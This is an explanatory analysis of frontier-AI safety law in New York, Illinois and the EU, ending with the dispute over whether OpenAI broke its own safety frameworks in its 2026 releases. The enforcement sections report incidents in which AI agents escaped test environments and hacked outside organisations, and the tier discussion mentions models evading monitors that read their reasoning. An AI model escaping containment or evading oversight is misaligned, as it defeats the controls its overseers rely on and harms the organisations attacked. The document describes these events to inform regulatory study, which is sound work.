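New York's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer on the same four grounds as California's. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private parties cannot sue under the act.

When Larkfield skipped the trial for L5 and then reported that it had followed its framework, it committed at least two violations. The maximum penalty for two violations is $2 million in California. In New York it could be $4 million, or $16 million if a court counted all six possible violations. The New York totals assume that each violation after the first in a single case is a "subsequent" one. Larkfield would argue that the higher maximum is for developers that offend again after a court has penalised them, and the act does not settle the point. Under the June version, two violations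 could have cost $40 million, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to take L5 off the market.

The act has no whistleblower protections, so a tester who knows about the skipped trial would have to rely on other employment law. Officials have somewhat better access to information about internal use than in California. As in California, large frontier developers must send summaries every three months, but they need the state's agreement to use a different schedule, and the office that receives the summaries must consider passing them to the Attorney General.

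On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### What the new office can require

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The large frontier developers share DIGIT's costs. California has no equivalent office. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September 2026.

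From January, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paying its share. This requirement works more like a register than a licence. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its major owners and three people officials can contact. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information.

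DIGIT's rulemaking power could matter more. The office may adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring developers to send their frameworks to DIGIT.

The reach of this power depends on the kind of rule. DIGIT could very probably require Larkfield to state its threshold as a number, give the size of its trial and publish both groups' averages. Such a rule would both explain what "in detail" means and require publication. DIGIT could probably also make developers publish their reasons for releasing a model. California's bill required this until the state's legislature removed the provision.

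A rule capping Larkfield's threshold at a quarter above the browser group's score would be much harder to defend. The act requires developers to describe the thresholds "used by" them and doesn't give DIGIT the job of choosing them. New York's courts have also stopped agencies from making major policy choices that belong to legislators. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for that reason. A developer could add that the legislature had considered an outside safety standard for AI and repealed it.

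The penalty clause supports the same reading. A developer that published a framework without the numbers DIGIT required could be penalized, because failing to publish a "compliant document" is one of the four grounds for a penalty. But if DIGIT ordered every developer to install a particular safeguard, a developer that refused would not clearly fall under any of the four grounds unless its own framework promised that safeguard. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. The state would probably need a new statute to do that.

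DIGIT's power over detail could still change what developers have to do. If it required a figure for the share of dangerous requests a filter must block, Larkfield would have to commit to one and would then have to meet it under the adherence duty. Outsiders could also compare that figure with other companies' figures. But Larkfield would set the figure itself, so it could satisfy the rule by choosing 60 per cent instead of 95.

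DIGIT has opened registration, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have proposed any rules on what a framework must contain. From 2028 it must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the original act's Senate sponsor, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* that the bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. It would also let the Attorney General seek court orders restricting a model's deployment, which could serve some of the purpose of the ban that lawmakers gave up in March.

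The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. Its supporters want to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. Those companies can have too little revenue to fall under the present act's main duties. The act's June 2025 version, which counted spending on computing, would have covered many of them.

### Illinois and the annual audit

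Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The act uses California's wording on content, so a developer must describe how it "approaches" the ten topics but need not give detail. The duty to follow the framework and the ban on false statements also follow California's law. The penalties are the same as New York's, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Unlike New York's law, which lets DIGIT make rules about frameworks, the Illinois act gives no agency that power.

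The Illinois law requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York requires an independent compliance audit. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

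The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

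An audit of this kind would probably catch Larkfield's conduct over L5. The framework requires a trial before each release, so the auditor would ask for the results and find none. California's Attorney General would need a tip from an employee to learn this.

The audit would do much less about a lax threshold. The auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, none of which sets a minimum level of safety. If Larkfield had adopted the looser threshold and followed it, the auditor could correctly report full compliance. The auditor could recommend better procedures for following the framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

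The audit itself also has weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The developer can redact the report for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, even in the copy the Attorney General asks for, so officials may see less than the auditor did. The act penalises a developer for failing to have an audit, but not for receiving a bad report. A bad report matters mainly as evidence that the developer has broken its framework, which is a separate violation.

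The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The ban on false statements has no later start date, so it appears to apply from 2027. A developer that already has a framework because of California's law could therefore be liable in Illinois for lying about its compliance before Illinois requires it to have a framework.

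Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate everywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same emphasis on published frameworks in bills in Michigan and elsewhere, though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises companies to check whether they can adapt their existing governance documents.

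A developer that takes this advice may well publish one framework for all three states. It would then have to write the whole framework in the detail New York requires, and an Illinois auditor would check whether the developer had followed it. If the auditor reported a skipped test, the attorneys general of California and New York could read the finding on the developer's website and use it in their own cases, unless the developer had redacted it.

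## The EU Code of Practice: a self-written framework inside a regulator's outline

Article 55 of the AI Act gives four duties to developers that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk in the European Union. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure their models and the hardware that runs them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unlike the American laws, the Act has no revenue threshold.

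Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't require a safety framework. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how developers should carry out their duties. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 participants, including companies and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The first of the ten commitments in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework.

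In the EU, only the AI Act is binding, so a developer that breaks its own framework does not commit an offence by that alone. If Larkfield, the invented developer, skips a trial that its framework requires, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty for the omission itself. The European Commission would have to show that Larkfield had also breached Article 55, for instance because it had no adequate evaluation of the model without the trial. The framework would be important evidence.

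### Writing, applying and notifying the framework

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a developer must describe in its framework how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and when during a model's development it will run quick tests. It must also set out its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must name who is responsible for what, say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, and describe how it will update the framework.

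The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the developer must state its assumptions. None of the ten topics in the American laws covers such a forecast.

Measure 1.2, the Code's version of the adherence duty, requires signatories to implement the processes in their framework. They must run quick tests throughout a model's life, monitor it after release and take account of serious incidents. Before they release a model in the EU, they must also complete a full assessment, in which they identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and start the assessment again. The multiple-choice quiz that Larkfield wrongly used in place of its graduate trial would be a reasonable quick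 test during training, but the full assessment would need something more rigorous.

Under Measure 1.4, the developer must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. A framework is "confirmed" when it has passed the developer's own approval process. The developer must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model's release. If Larkfield confirmed its framework two weeks before release and took the full five business days to provide the copy, the AI Office would receive it about a week before the release.

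EU officials receive the full framework, but the public may see much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. In California, the public gets the framework, but no official has to examine it.

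### How a developer decides what risk is acceptable

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. California's law does not include manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so a framework Larkfield wrote only for California could be incomplete under the Code.

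For each of the four risks, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Larkfield's biology threshold of 55 is measurable, but L4 has already crossed it, so Larkfield would need to add a higher tier. It might set one at 77, which is 75% above the browser group's 44, and say what further safeguards a model would need at that level.

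The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers and justify how they keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also apply a safety margin that allows for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and people getting round its safeguards. Larkfield might use a margin of five points, so a model scoring 50 would need the same safeguards as one scoring 55.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. California's law has no general rule against releasing a model whose risks the developer considers unacceptable.

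Under Measure 7.2, the developer must use its Model Report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. The developer must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and give at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

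In its report on L4, Larkfield would have to give both groups' scores, which California might not require, and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable when its filter still let through 3 per cent of dangerous requests. Larkfield might add that this justification would fail if someone published a reliable way round the filter. If that happened, it would have to update the report.

Developers must normally send the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version, including the justification, without delay. The AI Office therefore has little or no time to study the report before the public can use the model.

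The Code lets developers update their frameworks as long as they record what changed and why. CSET therefore overstates the constraint when it argues that setting criteria in advance prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. The AI Office can still compare a developer's eventual decision with the criteria.

### What the Code sets and what it leaves open

| Subject | What the Code sets | What the developer chooses |
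|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four compulsory risks and a process for finding others | Which other risks it identifies, and the scenarios it studies |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Safety margin | Must exist and allow for specified uncertainties | Its size |
| Tests | State-of-the-art methods, with outside evaluators in most cases | The particular tests and how much weight each carries |
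| Safeguards | Must be appropriate and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which ones to use and how well they must work |
| Security | A list of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same aims | How far to go beyond the minimum |
| Release | Only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | What counts as acceptable |

The Code is most prescriptive about testing and security. Evaluators must be able to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. Developers must protect their models against insiders and against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Models less capable than one anyone can already download are exempt from the security commitment.

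Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer can go without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

These rules would have stopped Larkfield from doing some things it could do in California, such as keeping all its testing in-house because it preferred to. But the Code doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster or a minimum score for a filter. Larkfield can even estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate", although its tiers have to be measurable.

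### Can the AI Office reject a framework that is too weak?

California's law would allow Larkfield to adopt the looser biology threshold (double the browser group's score), follow it, and therefore release L4 without a filter.

The Code has no procedure for approving or rejecting a framework. The AI Office receives the framework after the developer has confirmed it, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply, so the AI Office could not veto Larkfield's threshold in advance. But it could conclude that Larkfield had not followed the Code, because several of the Code's requirements concern the quality of a framework.

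The clearest requirement is that the framework must be "state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, so Larkfield could not defend its threshold merely by showing that some competitors had equally lax ones. The AI Office is well placed to see where the forefront is because it receives unredacted frameworks from every signatory the chapter covers.

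The tiers must also be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A tier so high that a dangerous model would never reach it doesn't serve that purpose. Larkfield would also have to justify how its threshold keeps the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could find the justification unconvincing. Under a recital, every commitment is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, so it would be harder for Larkfield to rely on a narrow reading.

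This gives the AI Office a good case against an extreme threshold but a weaker one against a merely lenient threshold. Researchers can compare two ways of testing a model and often agree on which is more rigorous, but they have no similar way to prove that a company should tolerate an improvement of 25 per cent over the browser group but not 40 per cent. CSET noted in 2025 that acceptable risk thresholds were "almost universally undefined" across the industry, so there may be no settled state of the art on thresholds for Larkfield to fall behind. CSET also reads the Code as letting developers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

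The AI Office can also rely on the Act itself. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that hasn't done so can't use compliance with its framework as a defence. If the Commission evaluates a model and finds "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", Article 93 lets it request further safeguards, even ones the framework doesn't require. For L4, it could request the filter that Larkfield had left out.

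The AI Office can act against a weak framework even though it has no formal power to reject one. It can refuse to accept the framework as evidence of compliance, and the Commission can request safeguards or impose a fine. No court has yet ruled on how weak a framework must be before the Commission can take these steps, and a fined developer could challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

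### What a developer gains by signing

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives from the EU's member states, have endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories that show compliance by adhering to the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used another method.

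CSET goes further and wrongly says that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act. Article 55 gives that presumption to developers that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that they comply.

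The Code is consistent with this. One of its stated objectives is to guide developers in showing compliance, while recognising that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Act's wording disproves CSET's reading, though the Code's phrase alone would not, because regulators can rebut some presumptions.

Signing can also reduce a fine. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the AI Office will take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount, although following the Code does not rule out a fine. The AI Office also said that it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they failed to implement the whole Code immediately, but that full enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026.

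Signing the Code helps a developer much less if it then ignores the Code. Larkfield could not show that it complied with the Act by pointing to commitments it had not kept. Its own framework and Model Report would probably help the Commission prove that Larkfield had known what it should have done.

### Who has signed, and how the AI Office judges the rest

In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many are small firms with no model powerful enough to fall under the safety and security chapter. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

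Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and it was not on the list of signatories. Neither were the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies all have the same duties under Article 55 as the signatories if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU.

A company that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. According to Latham & Watkins, the company must explain how its measures meet the Act's requirements. It doesn't have to write the Code's form of framework, or any framework, though it would struggle to explain its approach without a similar document. A large American company such as Meta needs a framework anyway to comply with California law.

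Latham & Watkins says the AI Office may look for standards comparable to the Code's, but warns that holding companies that haven't signed to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature. The difference between these two approaches may be small in practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, infers from those requests that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

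A company that disagrees with the Code on some point, such as the need for outside evaluators, has one advantage if it hasn't signed: it can argue that its own method satisfies Article 55 without having committed to the Code's. But it can't rely on the Code to show compliance, and the Commission may ask it for more evidence.

### Fines and powers

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had a turnover of €800 million, the maximum would be €24 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

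A developer risks a fine if it infringes the Act, ignores a formal request for information, refuses access to a model, fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If Larkfield answered a formal request by reporting the tests that L5 passed and leaving out the trial it never ran, the Commission could fine it for giving incomplete information without showing that the answer was false.

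The rule on misleading information clearly covers answers to formal requests, because each request must warn of the fines for a misleading answer. It's less clear whether the rule covers a false Model Report that a signatory sends without a formal request. The Commission could avoid this uncertainty by formally requesting the same information. The rule would not cover a false claim Larkfield made in a press interview, since Larkfield would not have supplied it to the Commission.

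The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines. In serious cases, it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. If a developer such as Larkfield voluntarily offers to add safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

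Developers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it discover a skipped test that a developer's documents do not reveal.

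### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, reports more than thirty recipients. Some requests concerned copyright and training data rather than safety.

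The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an October report by Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which said the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests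 about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but did not name the companies.

The Code sets its own requirements on each of those subjects. The AI Office seems to have started with them rather than with the harder question of whether a developer has set its risk thresholds too high. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules, or restricted or recalled any model.

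Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports another possible breach. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could check whether companies follow their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents.

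Any penalty for the escapes may depend on whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some lawyers disagree, according to Constantin, because the Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company puts a product on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

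Signatories have weaker grounds to object, since they agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release. But any fine must have a legal basis in the Act. If the exemption covers testing, the Commission might be unable to fine Larkfield for breaking a promise in its framework to keep an unreleased model in a sealed environment.

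## OpenAI's 2026 releases and the claim that it broke its own framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking its own safety framework. In February it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In September it objected to three more releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model OpenAI had made widely available. Both accusations rely on California's SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own framework, whether or not a violation harms anyone.

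### Three releases without risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For most of these, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability. In cybersecurity, a tier 1 model helps with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems with no human help.

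The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model since, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave none. They used a different scale, with levels of High and Critical, from an older company policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement, the same ratings as in the preview card. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2026).

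OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship between the two documents similarly when it announced the newer framework in May.

That reply doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. It could succeed if the newer document were not the legal benchmark, if OpenAI had never promised to use the tiers, or if the older ratings served the same purpose.

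### Which of the two documents binds OpenAI

In the newer document, OpenAI writes that, under California's law, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" (FGF abbreviates the document's title). It could therefore hardly ask a court to judge it by the Preparedness Framework instead.

Whether the Preparedness Framework also binds OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details on how it decides on releases. Since SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, the Attorney General could argue that both documents qualify as frameworks. OpenAI could reply that it uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law, which is a reasonable answer for promises that appear only in that document.

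The answer matters because only the older document lists the safeguards that each level of ability requires. In the newer one, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it ties no particular safeguard to any tier. Moving a model from tier 2 to tier 3 would therefore not, by itself, oblige OpenAI to add anything specific. Forlini overstates what the newer document contains by reporting that OpenAI committed itself to different mitigations for each tier.

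Anthropic also has two documents. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher argues that, as a result, only the vague commitments are legally binding. A company may have honest reasons for the split, such as wanting to revise a research policy often without reopening a legal document each time. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science as well as to record its practices. But readers can't assume that the state can enforce a specific promise they find in one of the documents.

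### What OpenAI promised about tiers

Two sentences in the newer framework differ on how firmly OpenAI commits to using risk tiers. OpenAI says that when it analyses risks, it estimates them with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it much discretion. But when it explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", without that qualification.

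The two are compatible if OpenAI may estimate a risk by other means but must compare the model with the tiers before it accepts the remaining risk. That comparison is hard to make without forming a view on which tier the model belongs in. The Midas Project therefore has the stronger argument on whether OpenAI promised to determine a tier, at least for risks that have tiers.

OpenAI's published document sets no risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. This part of the claim is weak in California, because OpenAI could hardly have reviewed tiers it had not written and SB 53 does not count manipulation as a catastrophic risk. The missing tiers are a bigger problem in the EU, where the Code of Practice requires measurable tiers for all four risks. However, OpenAI presents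 the document as a public summary of its EU framework, and the full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more detail.

OpenAI does have tiers for loss of control. It warns that most of them are exploratory and "may evolve substantially", but that is not a reason to ignore them now. OpenAI also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.

OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model, but it doesn't promise to publish the model's tier. A system card that omits the tier therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned one.

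SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring the transparency report to summarise the results of a developer's assessments under its framework. OpenAI treats this report and the Model Report it prepares under the EU Code as the same thing. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office and may never become public, while California requires the transparency report to be published. If OpenAI had recorded its tiers only in a document for European officials, it would have kept its own promise but arguably left the results out of its Californian report.

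Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published cards how serious the omission is. OpenAI may have given GPT-6 Astra a loss-of-control tier and kept it private, in which case it followed its framework but published an incomplete summary. It may have assessed the risk without using tiers, in which case it would have to rely on the words "where appropriate and practicable". Or it may not have assessed that risk under the framework, which would be a plain breach. The Attorney General would need OpenAI's internal records to establish which happened.

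### Whether the older ratings can stand in for tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High biological and chemical ability in almost exactly the words of tier 2 in the newer document, and Critical in the words of tier 3. The cybersecurity definitions match nearly as closely. Readers can therefore mostly translate the cards' ratings for weapons and cyberattacks, reading GPT-5.6's High ratings as tier 2 and GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating as tier 3. The cards plainly address two of the four categories, although Forlini reports that no section corresponds to any of them. Omitting the tier labels for those two would be a small fault and should attract a small penalty at most.

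The translation works better for a model's abilities than for OpenAI's conclusions about safety. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework, like SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 without being severe under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but when it finds under the Preparedness Framework that it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, it has not necessarily considered every disaster that SB 53 covers.

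GPT-6 Astra's rating also creates a problem under the EU Code, which requires at least one tier that a developer's models have not reached. If Critical corresponds to tier 3, GPT-6 Astra is already at the top of the cybersecurity scale that OpenAI published in May, and the company needs to add a higher tier.

The older Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control. The nearest is its rating for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI names as one source of the risk. A model is High in self-improvement if it is as useful to OpenAI's researchers as a capable mid-career engineer would be. A model reaches tier 2 in loss of control only if it matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A self-improvement rating is little evidence of whether a model can evade detection. The Preparedness Framework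 discusses autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, but does not set High or Critical levels for them.

OpenAI could point to the alignment evaluations in the GPT-6 Astra card, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A court might accept these as, in substance, an assessment of loss of control, but readers would still have to work out where the model falls on OpenAI's scale. The omission is the strongest part of the September claim. It is also hard to excuse as a technicality, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

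The Midas Project counts at least three violations, one for each release, which would make the maximum penalty $3 million. The count could be lower, because OpenAI might argue that the GPT-5.6 preview and the July launch were a single release. SB 53 does not treat a model as released if outsiders get access mainly to develop or evaluate it. OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and kept testing the model during the preview. The count could also be higher, because GPT-5.6 is a family of three models.

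OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card twice later in September. According to OpenAI's change log, the company added results from updated alignment evaluations on the 22nd and an appendix about a new line of always-on agents on the 29th. OpenAI did not mention risk tiers in either entry.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

The February claim concerned the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had not yet published the newer document. OpenAI responded that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

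OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it could not rule this out and decided to assume it. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's indicator tests. In one test, it completed 80 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

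A table in the Preparedness Framework lists requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity, including safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, meaning a model causing harm on its own initiative. OpenAI did not claim to have met that standard. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework describes. The dispute was therefore about whether the framework required these safeguards.

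OpenAI's case depends on the neighbouring column of the table, which describes the risks. There it wrote that a model able to get round its monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said in a system card note that it had recently realised its wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework's method gives this reading some support, because OpenAI says there that it chooses safeguards by first identifying plausible ways a risk could arise, and a safeguard has little purpose if the risk cannot arise.

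The Midas Project's case depends on the list of safeguards itself. The item on misalignment has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. If OpenAI had wanted a second condition, it could have written one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

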